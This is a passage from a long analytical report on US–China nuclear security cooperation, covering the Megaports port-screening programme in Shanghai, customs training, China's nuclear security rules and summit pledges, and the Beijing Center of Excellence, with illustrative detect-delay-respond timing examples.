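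Because the system scanned only exports, it mainly protected other countries from cargo leaving China. That suited Washington, whose chief worry was a bomb arriving by sea. It gave China less protection, which may help explain why China paid so little. GAO estimated that the Shanghai system scanned 81 percent of the port's total container volume, but that is hard to reconcile with scanning only exports unless the figure means 81 percent of exports.

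China also agreed to screening at only one port, although twelve Chinese ports were in the top 100 in NNSA's model. The model ranked 1,100 foreign ports by how attractive they would be to a nuclear smuggler, basing three-quarters of the score on the volume of traffic that monitors could scan and a quarter on the threat in the country.

GAO listed these terms among its examples of partners not participating fully. That criticism is fair, because a single port with no shared data gave NNSA much less than it wanted, but the terms had an advantage that GAO did not consider. Many host countries were struggling to maintain American equipment and pay the staff who ran it. In one Caribbean country, American officers heard alarms go on for between several hours and a week before local customs officers responded. Panama's customs officials said their four Megaports scanned less than 1 percent of the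 containers passing through. China had suppliers who could repair its monitors and a customs service that could afford to run them, so it was less likely to let the system decay once the Americans left.

### The audit of 2012

GAO examined Megaports from August 2011 to October 2012. Its staff analysed NNSA's plans and spending, interviewed officials, and visited eight ports in Belgium, the Dominican Republic, Jamaica, Panama and Spain. GAO did not choose the ports at random and warned that its observations there might not apply to other ports. It visited no Chinese port for this audit. Its information on Shanghai came from NNSA, its laboratories and their documents, so the findings on spending are firmer than those on how the system worked in Shanghai.

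NNSA had spent about $850 million on Megaports worldwide by December 2011 and had completed 42 of 100 planned ports by August 2012. It had spent about $19.1 million on Shanghai, compared with an average of $16.6 million per country. China had contributed an estimated $256,000, or just over 1 percent of the total for the port.

On this evidence, China paid very little. GAO's text names Panama and China as the smallest contributors, although its table puts Singapore's $160,000 between the two. Most of the 33 countries had no formal cost-sharing arrangement. GAO could not verify the estimates, which left out informal contributions and the cost of running the equipment after the handover. But Belgium's contribution of about $17 million shows that a country that wanted the system could pay for much of it.

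NNSA could not show whether any of this money was reducing smuggling. It measured performance by how many ports had equipment and how many of those had shared the cost, neither of which showed whether anyone was using the monitors. The count of working ports included Southampton in Britain, where NNSA had ended the operation in 2010.

Thirteen countries had reported about 155 interceptions of radioactive material, although NNSA did not publish what they were. The examples officials gave GAO were contaminated scrap metal in Jamaica, improperly discarded medical isotopes in Spain and 15 contaminated containers from Japan that reached Belgium after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Finding these protects dockworkers and consumers, but none came from a terrorist plot. NNSA officials thought the main benefit was deterrence, which they admitted was difficult to measure.

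By then the White House had lost enthusiasm for Megaports, and its budget proposal for 2013 would have cut the programme's funding by 85 percent, from $132.7 million to $19.6 million. White House budget staff argued that NNSA had already equipped many of the most important ports, that the detectors had technical limits, and that nobody could show what further expansion would achieve. They preferred to protect funding for programmes that secured or removed nuclear material at its source. This was sensible if money was short, because it is much easier to guard a storeroom than to monitor the world's shipping.

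Congress had not settled the budget when GAO finished its work. A House committee supported the cut, while a Senate committee feared that it would leave too little to maintain the existing ports. Without waiting for a decision, NNSA suspended negotiations with 17 countries and cancelled equipment for five others. Its officials had been discussing more ports with China, and they told GAO that the proposed cut made those ports uncertain. Megaports may therefore have stopped at one Chinese port partly because of China's caution and partly because Washington was running out of money for the program.

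From 2014 to 2016, NNSA used a new measure. According to the GAO page that tracks the audit's recommendations, it counted the ports and other sites that partner countries kept running. This is better than counting installations, but it doesn't show how much smuggling the monitors find or prevent.

### Training customs officers at Qinhuangdao

The monitors were of little use unless someone could interpret their alarms. In January 2011, during President Hu Jintao's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a radiation detection training centre in China, as World Nuclear News' *USA and China cooperate on nuclear security* reported. It opened in 2012 at the Chinese customs training centre in Qinhuangdao, a port city east of Beijing, and trained customs officers. The larger Center of Excellence in Beijing, agreed on during the same visit, was for people who protect nuclear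 sites and materials.

Deputy Secretary Daniel Poneman signed the US Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Chinese customs. The memorandum listed subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, the basics of radiation, protection from it, and the packaging and transport of radioactive material. Packaging matters because hospitals and factories routinely and legally ship radioactive sources, and an officer has to recognise a proper shipment. The two sides shared the cost.

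The centre also took students from outside mainland China. In January 2014, 27 people from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macao, Malaysia, Russia and Singapore attended a week-long workshop there, according to *Asia Pacific Region Workshop on Radiation Detection Technology*, a notice from the World Customs Organization's Asia Pacific arm. China, which had at first received American training, was now helping to provide it to others. The instructors came from the US Department of Energy and from several Chinese bodies, including customs, the China Atomic Energy Authority and Tsinghua University. Participants compared their countries' methods and practised interpreting readings from the centre's scanners.

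By the time the Yangshan system was transferred, the centre had trained hundreds of Chinese customs officers, according to an NNSA announcement on CBRNE Central, a news site about chemical, biological and nuclear threats. That figure does not measure how well the officers learned, but training was probably the part of the programme that spread furthest in China, because an officer who studied at Qinhuangdao could apply the same methods at any port or land crossing.

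### The handover and China's own network

NNSA finished installing the equipment at Yangshan in November 2011, then worked with Chinese customs for three years so that customs could run the system alone. GAO had listed the transfer as planned for December 2014, so the handover ceremony probably took place around then or soon afterwards. Chinese customs promised to operate and maintain the system over the long term. David Huizenga of NNSA spoke of "a new phase" in the relationship, and the two sides agreed to keep working together on technical matters as China installed detectors elsewhere.

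China went on to build a far larger system. By the end of 2018, it had nearly 2,500 portal monitors at its ports and border crossings, according to *Development and Application of China Customs Radiation Detection Integrated System*, a paper by Hou, Liu and Zhan for an IAEA conference. The 18 sets at Yangshan would be less than 1 percent of that number.

It is uncertain how much of this growth came from the American programme. Hou and colleagues worked at the Chinese Academy of Customs Administration in Qinhuangdao, whose president had handed out the certificates at the 2014 workshop, so some of the expertise may well have come from the joint training. But they do not mention Megaports. Chinese companies were already making portal monitors in 2006, and customs later had more than 20 kinds from different suppliers. The United States seems more likely to have sped up something China wanted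 to do anyway than to have started it.

Most of these monitors worked separately until 2018, and staff at each site handled their own alarms. Chinese customs then developed a national network and tested it in Shanghai and in Urumqi in the far west. The network sends alarms, camera images and reports of equipment faults from each customs house to its district and on to headquarters in Beijing. When an alarm sounds, local officers confirm it, find and identify the source, and decide what to do with the cargo, recording the result of each step. They can view the customs declaration on the same system. Headquarters reviews the national figures every month and shares typical cases with the ports.

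Chinese customs built its own version of the central oversight that Oak Ridge had provided for other countries. It evidently valued the data and had objected only to giving them to the United States.

These claims come from the customs service itself. Hou and colleagues report that the software passed all its functional tests, which shows that the network could transmit and display data but not how well the monitors detect anything. They also give the number of security tests as "X rounds", apparently a placeholder they forgot to replace.

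### Whether the programmes still operate

Yangshan's customs officers have kept screening for radiation since the Americans handed over the equipment. In one case they found caesium-137 in nearly 200 tons of imported pine boards and sent the shipment back, according to Shine's *Nuke radiation material detected in imported wooden boards*. Chinese customs therefore now screens imports, which the joint project had left out. Shanghai remains the world's busiest container port and handled the equivalent of more than 55 million 20-foot containers in 2025, according to China Daily's *Customs officials share insights on securing borders, streamlining trade* (2026).

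Megaports in mainland China, however, appears to be over as a joint programme. NNSA has absorbed the initiative into a wider effort called Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence. The American government's list of international energy agreements has an entry that appears to be the port memorandum, the US Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Chinese customs and the quarantine agency, and marks it as expired. The list marks the Qinhuangdao agreement as active, but this means only that the document is still in force, not that Americans still teach there.

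The status of CSI is less clear. GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2022) reports that CSI officers still worked largely from foreign ports when COVID-19 lockdowns disrupted their work. But US customs had been moving some of its targeting work back to the United States since before 2013, and officers can review manifests from Shanghai there. CSI could therefore continue in China with very few or no American officers at the ports. There is no clear public evidence that any were still working in Shanghai or Shenzhen in 2026.

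## China's reforms, the Nuclear Security Summits and the multilateral agreements

Port monitors can only catch nuclear material after it has been stolen. Preventing theft depends on security at the reactors, fuel plants and storage sites where it is kept. American specialists could train Chinese staff and recommend methods, but only the Chinese government could write the rules, pay for the guards and punish managers who ignored them. The joint work therefore depended heavily on how much China wanted nuclear security for its own reasons.

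### Why China took nuclear security up

China's leaders seem to have begun the reforms mainly for diplomatic reasons rather than out of fear of nuclear terrorists. The fullest independent account is *China's Nuclear Security* (2016) by the Harvard physicist Hui Zhang, which draws on interviews with Chinese nuclear experts, many of them anonymous. They said that China acted largely to fulfil its international pledges and to look like a responsible country. Helping to prevent nuclear terrorism was also good for relations with the United States, which had made it a top priority. Many of the experts thought it extremely unlikely that terrorists would obtain a weapon or fissile material inside China, and they worried more about a dirty bomb.

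This is second-hand evidence, since the experts were describing their leaders' motives. But they had little reason to play down the threat when talking to a researcher who was urging China to take it more seriously, so their account is fairly believable.

Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security at seven sites that held radioactive sources near the venues, and the Chinese government then asked for more upgrades and training, according to Pregenzer. This is the clearest documented case of China wanting protection for itself, though it concerned material for a dirty bomb, not a nuclear weapon.

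China also had more and more power reactors to protect, with 30 in February 2016 and 59 at the end of 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). President Xi Jinping told the 2014 summit that without safety and security, dark clouds would hang over the future of nuclear energy. An attack on a nuclear site, even in another country, could turn the public and investors against new plants. The link between Xi's concern and particular rules is an inference. His concern would also be a better explanation for protecting power stations against sabotage than for securing bomb material, since the stations use low-enriched fuel, which is unsuitable for bombs.

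Terrorism in China became much worse from 2013. In March 2014, eight attackers with knives killed 29 people at Kunming railway station, and two months later a car bomb killed 31 at a market in Urumqi. Zhang attributes more than forty attacks to a Uighur separatist group, relying partly on China's police ministry for his account of the group. He mentions no attack on a nuclear site and notes that the attackers had not yet tried a complex assault on a heavily guarded target. The violence may have contributed to the security laws of 2015, but China issued its main guidelines on guarding nuclear sites in 2008, before the violence worsened.

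*Promising China-U.S. Nuclear Partnership Makes Progress* (China-US Focus, 2016) suggests a further motive. China had joined most international bodies after others had written the rules, but nuclear terrorism was a new enough subject for China to help write them. This is plausible, though it is an outsider's reading of Beijing's thinking.

The other is access to American technology. The evidence for this is stronger, but it concerns export controls. In 1996 it emerged that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan ring magnets, which are parts for enrichment machines. According to Pan, Washington then insisted that China tighten its export controls before American companies could sell it nuclear technology. China did so, and in 2006 the US government approved the sale of Westinghouse reactors and their technology. There is no sign of a similar bargain over guards, locks and accounting.

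China's wish for good standing, especially in Washington, therefore seems to have mattered most at the beginning. It was enough to start the work, but it made China's interest in joint projects, unlike its interest in protecting its own reactors, depend on relations with the United States.

### The rules on guarding and counting material

Chinese nuclear rules come in four tiers. The legislature passes laws, the State Council (the cabinet) issues regulations, government departments issue rules, and regulators publish guidelines. The guidelines are not legally binding, but Zhang reports that operators treat them as compulsory. Most of the detail is in the lower tiers because they are easier to change.

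| Year | Legal text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Regulations on Nuclear Materials Control | Basic state control of nuclear material |
| 1990 | Rules implementing the 1987 regulations | A national system for accounting and control |
| 1997 | Rules on inspecting material control and on security at nuclear power plants | Checks by the state and protection of power stations |
| 2008 | Guidelines on physical protection and material accounting | Protection against a defined attacker; analysis of weak points |
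| 2015 | National Security Law and Counter-Terrorism Law | A general legal basis for action against nuclear threats and terrorism |
| 2018 | Nuclear Safety Law takes effect | The first national law devoted to nuclear safety |
| 2026 | Atomic Energy Law takes effect | An overall framework for nuclear energy |

The 2008 guidelines made the biggest change. Before September 2001, Chinese engineers designed nuclear sites mainly to withstand accidents and natural disasters. Under the new guidelines, every civilian site was to plan for a design basis threat, which is a description of the attackers the site must be able to defeat, including outsiders, employees, and the two working together.

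The description matters because guards must arrive before thieves break in, and the thieves' tools affect how long that takes. Suppose a sensor on the fence detects thieves who need ten minutes to cut through the doors of a vault. Guards who arrive after six minutes can stop them. If the thieves have explosives and need only four minutes, the same guards arrive too late. A designer who assumes that thieves have only hand tools may therefore build a system that fails in a real attack. Chinese regulators required operators to coordinate detection, delay and response so that guards would arrive in time.

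China also grades protection by how useful the material would be to a thief. The strictest category begins at 2 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235. These amounts are respectively a quarter and a fifth of the IAEA's thresholds for a bomb, which is sensible because a group could steal from more than one place. Sites in this category need a hardened alarm station and round-the-clock armed guards. Their most sensitive areas have two locks, and nobody may enter alone.

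Material accounting, the main check on theft by employees, is fairly easy when the material is in sealed fuel rods that inspectors can count. It is much harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to extract the plutonium. If a plant handled 4 kilograms of plutonium a day and could measure it to within 1 percent, the measurement could be off by 40 grams. An employee who stole 30 grams a day might never cause a suspicious reading, but after 267 days would have 8 kilograms, enough for a bomb. Zhang thought China's accounting might miss such gradual thefts, and pointed to accounting problems at the country's pilot reprocessing plant.

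Experts at China's nuclear safety regulator told Zhang that the country had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on security upgrades between 2010 and 2016. Power stations installed metal detectors, radiation detectors, biometric identity checks and video monitoring at their entrances. The China Atomic Energy Authority (CAEA) used to get technical advice from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, one of the bodies it regulated, so in 2011 it set up the State Nuclear Security Technology Center to advise it instead.

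American training helped too. In *Continuing and Expanding US-China Cooperation on Nuclear Security*, Zhang describes visits to American sites and workshops on subjects such as stopping thefts by employees. Pregenzer lists workshops on design basis threats and on finding a site's weak points, which are the methods in the 2008 guidelines. This overlap does not show how much of the guidelines' text came from the Americans.

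In July 2014, CAEA inspected the Daya Bay power station near Hong Kong without warning. The station was one of eight plants CAEA had selected for checks. Surprise inspections are a better test than announced ones because managers cannot prepare for them. CAEA did not publish the results.

The best test of guards is a force-on-force exercise, in which a team plays the attackers and tries to win. No Chinese regulation required one in 2016. China had held an exercise called Shield 2015 the year before, with 2,900 participants, but it practised the response to a nuclear accident. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) notes that China now also runs "Storm Series" exercises, which China says prepare it for nuclear terrorism. It is unclear whether these exercises include mock attackers and, if so, whether the attackers are free to choose their tactics.

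The laws took much longer than the guidelines. Officials submitted a draft Atomic Energy Law to the State Council at the end of 2014, and Zhang expected it to pass in 2016, but it did not take effect until January 2026. The Nuclear Safety Law passed in 2017, about when he expected. In 2015, CAEA also sent the State Council draft nuclear security regulations to replace rules written before the September 2001 attacks. The new regulations would probably matter more to a guard or a site manager than either law, but it is unclear whether the State Council ever issued them.

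### What independent assessments found

Zhang thought China's nuclear security had improved a great deal by 2016, but he found a serious gap in its guidelines. They required each site to have a design basis threat but set no national minimum, so operators worked out their own. An operator that pays for its own guards has a reason to assume attackers will be weak. Li Ganjie, then head of China's nuclear safety regulator, had acknowledged in 2008 that power stations designed in this way might not withstand a large, well-organised group with powerful weapons. Zhang did not expect the new laws to solve the problem. He proposed that every site should at least be able to defeat a modest group of well-armed outsiders working in more than one team, with help from a well-placed employee.

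Zhang also worried about complacency and corruption. Many senior people in the industry doubted that there was a credible threat, and people with such doubts tend to regard security drills as a waste of time. The general manager of China's largest state nuclear company from 2004 to 2009 went to prison for bribery. Neither that case nor the others Zhang lists involved nuclear material, but he is right that corruption among officials is a bad sign in an industry where theft by employees is one of the hardest threats to stop.

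The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Washington think tank, publishes an index that compares countries. According to NTI's *The Nuclear Security Index*, its ranking on theft covers the 22 countries that have at least 1 kilogram of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Each receives a score out of 100, which combines weighted scores in five categories:

- the quantity of material and the number of sites
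- security and control measures
- support for international norms, such as treaties
- domestic laws and capacity
- the risk environment, which includes corruption and political stability

China scored 65 and ranked 15th in NTI's 2026 nuclear security index, according to NTI's *What the data shows* (2026). The United States, which taught China much of its nuclear security, ranked 14th with 66. Its score had fallen ten points since 2023, the largest drop in the history of the index. NTI attributed the drop partly to executive orders that weakened the independence of the American nuclear regulator.

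Beijing Review (2014) gave China's 2014 score as 64, so the score seems to have risen by one point over twelve years of reform. The comparison is rough because NTI has changed its method. The overall score also hides large differences between categories. In NTI (2020), China received 89 for domestic laws and capacity and 79 for security measures, but only 40 for quantities and sites and 44 for the risk environment, which better guards and locks can do little to improve.

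Chinese experts complained to Beijing Review, a state-run magazine, that the index was unscientific. The index does have a weakness, because countries earn much of their score for having rules, whether or not anyone follows them. It is therefore more useful for finding missing rules than for judging how a site would cope with an attack. China is one of eight countries that reprocess used fuel, and of these only Japan requires its nuclear sites to train staff to recognise threats from colleagues. NTI also does not list China among the 14 countries that make operators assess their security culture, meaning how seriously staff take security. China has apparently made some progress on cyberattacks. Zhang found no specific Chinese rules on them for nuclear sites in 2016, but ten years later China was not among the nine countries that NTI listed as having no basic requirements.

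These assessments contain the least information about the military sector, which holds most of the bomb material. China has about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium available for weapons and 2.9 tonnes of military plutonium, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. By GAO's planning figures, that would be enough for 560 uranium devices and about 360 plutonium ones. In *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* (2016), Zhang wrote that the two countries had made remarkable strides "in every area except the one that arguably matters most". The defence laboratories had only indirect contact with the joint work, through CAEA, which regulates both the civilian and military sectors, and through a few people from defence institutions who reportedly attended workshops.

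China's foreign ministry maintains that the country's nuclear weapons "have never had any safety or security problems". This may be true, since armies guard such weapons closely, but outsiders can't check it. China has never published even the size of its arsenal, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). The ministry argues that disclosing sensitive information can harm nuclear security, which is a reasonable concern, because thieves could use details such as the number of guards at a site. However, Zhang was asking for general regulations, testing methods and yearly compliance reports, which China could publish without revealing such details.

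### Pledges at the four summits

President Barack Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits in 2010, and China's president attended all four. The leaders agreed on joint statements, but much of the practical work came from promises that countries made individually or in groups. The group promises were called gift baskets, which countries could choose to join. This suited China because no country had to accept a rule that another government had written. In 2014, President Xi Jinping insisted that countries had a right to choose the measures "best suited to their specific conditions".

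The table lists China's main pledges. It draws on Zhang's account and the *National Progress Report* that the Chinese government wrote for the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit.

| Summit | Pledge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2010 | Build a nuclear security training centre with the United States | Kept: it opened in March 2016 |
| Washington, 2010 | Convert a Chinese research reactor to low-enriched fuel | Kept: China finished the work in March 2016 |
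| Seoul, 2012 | Take further measures and improve nuclear security overall | Too vague to test |
| The Hague, 2014 | Invite the IAEA to review its physical protection | Kept: invitation in 2015, review in 2017 |
| Washington, 2016 | Join gift baskets on meeting IAEA security guidance and on continuing the work after the summits | Kept: China signed up |
| Washington, 2016 | Help convert Chinese-built reactors abroad | Partly kept: Ghana in 2017 and Nigeria in 2018 came first |
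| Washington, 2016 | Soon screen all containers entering or leaving Yangshan and Tianjin's Dongjiang port | Unclear |

China kept most of its verifiable promises. Its pledge in Seoul is the weakest, because a promise to improve "overall nuclear security" is almost impossible to break. President Hu Jintao said that China would take more measures and make sure its material was secure, according to *Advancing China's Nuclear Security* (2012). Zhang warned in the same paper that turning this into lasting practice would mean examining the whole nuclear sector for weak points.

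The IAEA review was more valuable. In such a review, experts from other countries compare a state's laws and the protection at its sites with international guidance. China's took place in 2017, a year later than planned, but it let foreigners examine a subject that China usually keeps secret. The results remain largely private. The Hiroshima report's list of countries that have published parts of their reports includes Australia, Canada, Japan and several European countries, but not China.

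China was less generous with money. By the end of 2015 it had given $1.15 million to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund, which pays for training and equipment in other countries. The United States had spent more than sixteen times as much on a single port in Shanghai.

Zhang credits the summits with a large part of China's progress after 2010, and the timing supports him. Three weeks after the Hague meeting, Xi made nuclear security part of China's national security system for the first time, and CAEA's surprise inspection of Daya Bay followed that July. Having to face fifty other leaders every two years gave China's president a reason to ask his officials what they had done. But the 2008 guidelines came before the first summit, so the meetings sped up reforms that were already under way.

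They also left China and the United States with real differences, though the two governments could still agree on how to guard stored nuclear material. China supports reprocessing, which produces more plutonium to guard, and is less concerned than the United States about the spread of enrichment technology. Chinese officials also thought the Americans treated the symptoms of terrorism and ignored its causes.

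When the summits ended in 2016, the leaders left action plans for five bodies. Three were established organisations: the United Nations, the IAEA and INTERPOL, which links national police forces. The other two were voluntary partnerships of governments, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism and the Global Partnership, which deals with all weapons of mass destruction. The Nautilus Institute's *Pressing Global Nuclear Security Problems and China's Response* describes these plans as guidance for later cooperation. None of the five bodies could put the same pressure on a president as the summits had.

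### Resolution 1540 and the two conventions

The broadest legal duty comes from Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council passed unanimously in April 2004, with China voting in favour. It binds every UN member, including those that have never signed a treaty on the subject. Each state must:

- give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- make it a crime for such groups to make, acquire, transport or use them
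- account for and protect related materials, and control its borders and exports

The resolution lets each government decide what laws and controls are appropriate, so governments can accept it easily, but it is hard to enforce. The same kind of duty could in principle apply to the misuse of AI. States report their measures to a Security Council committee. The committee visited China in October 2014, and China also hosted a course for the officials who handle the resolution in Asian and Pacific countries.

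In 2020, NTI gave China full marks for carrying out the resolution. Zhang had earlier found China's reports to the committee far too general to reassure anyone, and said the same of many other countries' reports. Both judgements can be right, because a government can pass all the required laws and still reveal very little about how well they work.

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material dates from 1980, and China joined in 1989. It originally obliged states mainly to protect material during international transport, make its theft a crime, and help one another recover it. The protection requirement did not cover most of the places where a theft might happen. A 2005 amendment extended it to material in use, storage and transport within a country, and also required states to protect nuclear sites against sabotage. China ratified the amendment in October 2008, the same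 year it issued its guidelines on physical protection.

The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, also from 2005, requires states to criminalize the possession of radioactive material or a nuclear device with intent to kill people or cause serious damage. A state that finds a suspect on its territory must prosecute or extradite that person. China ratified the convention in August 2010. The United States, which had pressed others to act, did not ratify either the convention or the amendment until 2015.

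China's record of joining these agreements is therefore very good, but Zhang found that it was slow to write its new obligations into domestic rules. The treaties also leave the same gap as the joint programmes, because the amended convention on physical protection does not apply to material that a state keeps for military purposes. A state could comply fully without telling anyone how it guards the uranium in its weapons complex.

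### The Global Initiative and what remains of the common framework

Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin announced the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism on 15 July 2006. Thirteen governments, including China's, held the first meeting in Morocco that October. *The Global Initiative To Combat Nuclear Terrorism*, from the US State Department, reports that the initiative had 75 partners within about two years.

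Countries that joined the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism accepted eight principles that are not legally binding. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, these include securing nuclear material, detecting smuggling, prosecuting terrorists, denying them places to hide their money, and sharing information. The partners mostly held workshops and exercises, nearly 80 by 2016 according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on the Contributions of the Global Initiative*. China took part in meetings and exercises, but its summit report mentions this only in passing and gives far more space to its work with the IAEA.

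The initiative was voluntary and had no permanent organisation of its own, so it depended on cooperation between its two co-chairs, Russia and the United States. It had 90 members at the last count in NTI's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*, but it appears to have been dormant since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

The United States has since helped to start a replacement without Russia as co-chair, the Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism. It organised the forum with Romania, and more than 200 people from 63 countries met in Bucharest in November 2024, according to Laili (2025), in *Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism (Global FTPRNT)*. The founding members include Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain. China appears to be absent from the Hiroshima report's table of participants. If so, it has lost one of the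 few bodies where Chinese and American officials practised responding to nuclear terrorism together, and has not joined the replacement.

The conventions have lasted better, since they remain in force even when relations between their members worsen. States will review the amended convention on physical protection in 2027, five years after the first review. Forty-seven countries have not ratified it, 18 of them in sub-Saharan Africa. China and the United States are both parties, and neither is among the countries that NTI criticises for failing to report their laws to the IAEA. According to NTI (2026), American and Chinese experts who met in Beijing in July 2026 discussed using the review to show that both countries still support the system. They also discussed helping other countries prepare for the review, which the two governments could do through the IAEA without first reviving their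 own programmes.

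## The Beijing Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security

The Center of Excellence gave the two governments a permanent place to work together on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. It is in a science park about 35 kilometres from central Beijing. When it opened, it was the largest nuclear project that both governments had directly funded, according to Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center goes online* (2016).

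### From the 2010 summit to the opening

Presidents Obama and Hu agreed on the centre in April 2010, at the first Nuclear Security Summit. The White House's *U.S., China Sign Agreement to Establish Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security* records that US energy secretary Steven Chu and CAEA chairman Chen Qiufa signed a memorandum of understanding in January 2011, which the two governments announced during Hu's state visit.

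Some official accounts give other dates for the memorandum. Sandia National Laboratories' *Chinese nuclear security center opens with help from Sandia Labs* gives 2010, probably because the presidents made their agreement that year. Slides on NTI's website give November 2011, when China founded the State Nuclear Security Technology Center to build and run the site. January 2011 must be right, since World Nuclear News reported the signing on 20 January. Yaegle, Marlow and colleagues (2016), who include staff of both agencies that signed, also give 2011 in *An Overview of the Collaboration*.

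Chu's successor, Ernest Moniz, travelled to Beijing for the foundation ceremony on 29 October 2013. Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center begins construction* (2013) reported that construction started that day, but China-US Focus' *China-U.S. Nuclear Security Center Starts Operation* (2016) says it started in December, so building work probably began some weeks after the ceremony. Moniz returned to open the centre with Vice-Premier Ma Kai on 18 March 2016, two weeks before the last summit.

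By then the two sides had already held more than 50 training courses and exchanges, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Secretary Moniz and Chinese Atomic Energy Authority* (2016). Chinese specialists had also begun teaching at power stations. In September 2015, for example, managers and security staff at the Hongyanhe plant in north-east China attended ten lectures in two days, as Zhang describes. At the new site, trainees could also handle the equipment.

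### Who paid for what

Under an April 2012 funding agreement, China paid to build and run the centre and the United States supplied specialist equipment. Gu, Zhai and colleagues (2016), who worked for the centre's operator, described these terms in a Chinese science journal. China News Service (2016) reported contributions of more than 360 million yuan from China (about $55 million at the exchange rate of the time) and 200 million yuan from the United States (about $31 million).

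China therefore paid almost two-thirds of the cost, compared with about 1 percent at Yangshan. The difference makes sense because the port monitors mainly protected other countries from cargo leaving China, while the centre was a Chinese institution that would train Chinese staff for as long as China had reactors.

The American sum is less certain. An unnamed US official told The Washington Times (2013) that Washington would spend $10 million on a building in Beijing. That does not match the Chinese figure or the agreement, since China was paying for the buildings. The official may have meant one department's share or an early estimate. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Fiscal Year 2016 Budget Estimates* (2015) put the Pentagon's nuclear security work in all countries, including centres of excellence, at about $20 million a year, so its contribution to the Beijing centre must have been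 modest or spread over several years.

That contribution was equipment for environmental testing, a mock emergency operations centre and guard training. The Energy Department equipped the rooms where trainees learn to protect and account for nuclear material, and provided laboratory instruments.

NNSA led the American side and drew on four national laboratories. Sandia advised on the design, operation and testing of the security system around a mock processing plant, and helped write courses. Los Alamos trained Chinese specialists to analyse nuclear material. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, and Pacific Northwest, in Washington state, contributed equipment and expertise to the design, though public accounts are vague about how they divided the work.

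Some Americans criticised the project. John Tkacik, a former State Department intelligence official, told The Washington Times that the Chinese "can afford to cover the entire cost". He was right, and China did cover most of it. Other critics objected that the know-how would reach plants that make nuclear weapons. A White House official replied that the centre would not help protect Chinese weapons.

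It was strange for either side to worry about this, since better security hardly affects the military balance. The weapons plants hold most of China's bomb material, so excluding them was the programme's main weakness, yet the White House cited the exclusion to reassure its critics.

### Detect, delay and respond

The centre has a bunker about the size of a volleyball court, with walls a metre thick. Three barrels in the middle stand in for containers of uranium or plutonium. When the journalist Richard Stone walked in with his hosts in 2017, sensors detected them and a loudspeaker repeated a warning in Chinese. His guide told him not to cross a yellow line on the floor, or a blanket of razor wire would drop from the ceiling. In a working bunker, if the wire failed to stop an intruder, machines would fill the room with fog, according to his *Science* article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's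 site.

A determined thief can get through wire and fog, but these barriers are meant to give the guards time to respond once the sensors have detected an intruder.

Suppose that thieves have to get through the following stages. The times are invented for illustration.

| Stage | Minutes needed | Minutes left when the stage begins |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the fence and reach the building | 2 | 14 |
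| Break down the door | 3 | 12 |
| Get past the razor wire | 4 | 9 |
| Find the barrels in the fog | 3 | 5 |
| Open a barrel and take the material | 2 | 2 |

An officer needs two minutes to check an alarm on camera, and the guards need eight more to arrive, for a total of ten. If a sensor on the fence raises the alarm, the thieves have 14 minutes of work left, so the guards arrive four minutes early. If the sensor is on the door, the guards arrive two minutes early. If it is inside the bunker, they arrive one minute late, however good the sensor is, because the time the thieves spent getting through barriers before the alarm doesn't help the guards.

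Suppose also that the fence and door sensors each notice an intruder nine times out of ten, and that their failures are unrelated. Both then fail only one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1), so the guards get a timely warning 99 percent of the time. Without the fog, the thieves would finish three minutes sooner, and the door alarm would come one minute too late. The guards would have to rely on the fence sensor alone, and the chance of a timely warning would drop to 90 percent. The fog machine therefore cuts the risk of a successful theft to a tenth, even though it detects nobody. The calculation is weakest in assuming that the failures are unrelated, because a corrupt employee could switch off both sensors.

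Sandia has taught this method to foreign specialists for many years. Hung Tzu-chieh (2006), a Taiwanese official who took an IAEA course there, described it as a cycle in which designers decide what they are protecting and from whom, then choose the sensors, barriers and guards. They simulate different attacks on the design on a computer, including attacks by insiders, and start again if the remaining risk is too high.

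### Practising on imitation sites

A replica of a nuclear fuel plant stands near the bunker. To check for theft, trainees follow mock material through the process, weigh and measure it at each step, and account for the residue left in the equipment. At a real plant, a mistake in such an exercise could stop production or set off a security alert.

Guards train on a shooting range and in mock rooms of a nuclear site. On the range, up to eight people at a time fire live rounds or laser guns at moving images on rubber screens up to 50 metres away, while machines produce wind, rain, snow, thunder and lightning. No live ammunition is used in the mock rooms. Chen and Liu explain in *SNSTC's Practice in Training and Human Capacity Building* that teams clear them one by one against the clock, facing mechanical targets and people who play the attackers. A squad from Kazakhstan trained at the centre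 in April 2017.

Managers practise in a mock command centre, where instructors simulate a terrorist attack or the theft of a radioactive source. The site also has an outdoor field for testing microwave and infrared sensors, buried cables and cameras.

Engineers in the environmental laboratory test detectors and alarms by exposing them to heat, damp, vibration, salt mist, blown sand, artificial sunlight and electromagnetic interference. A fence sensor that works in a Beijing office may fail in the Gobi desert. One that goes off whenever the wind blows is nearly as bad, because guards soon learn to ignore it.

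### Working out where uranium came from

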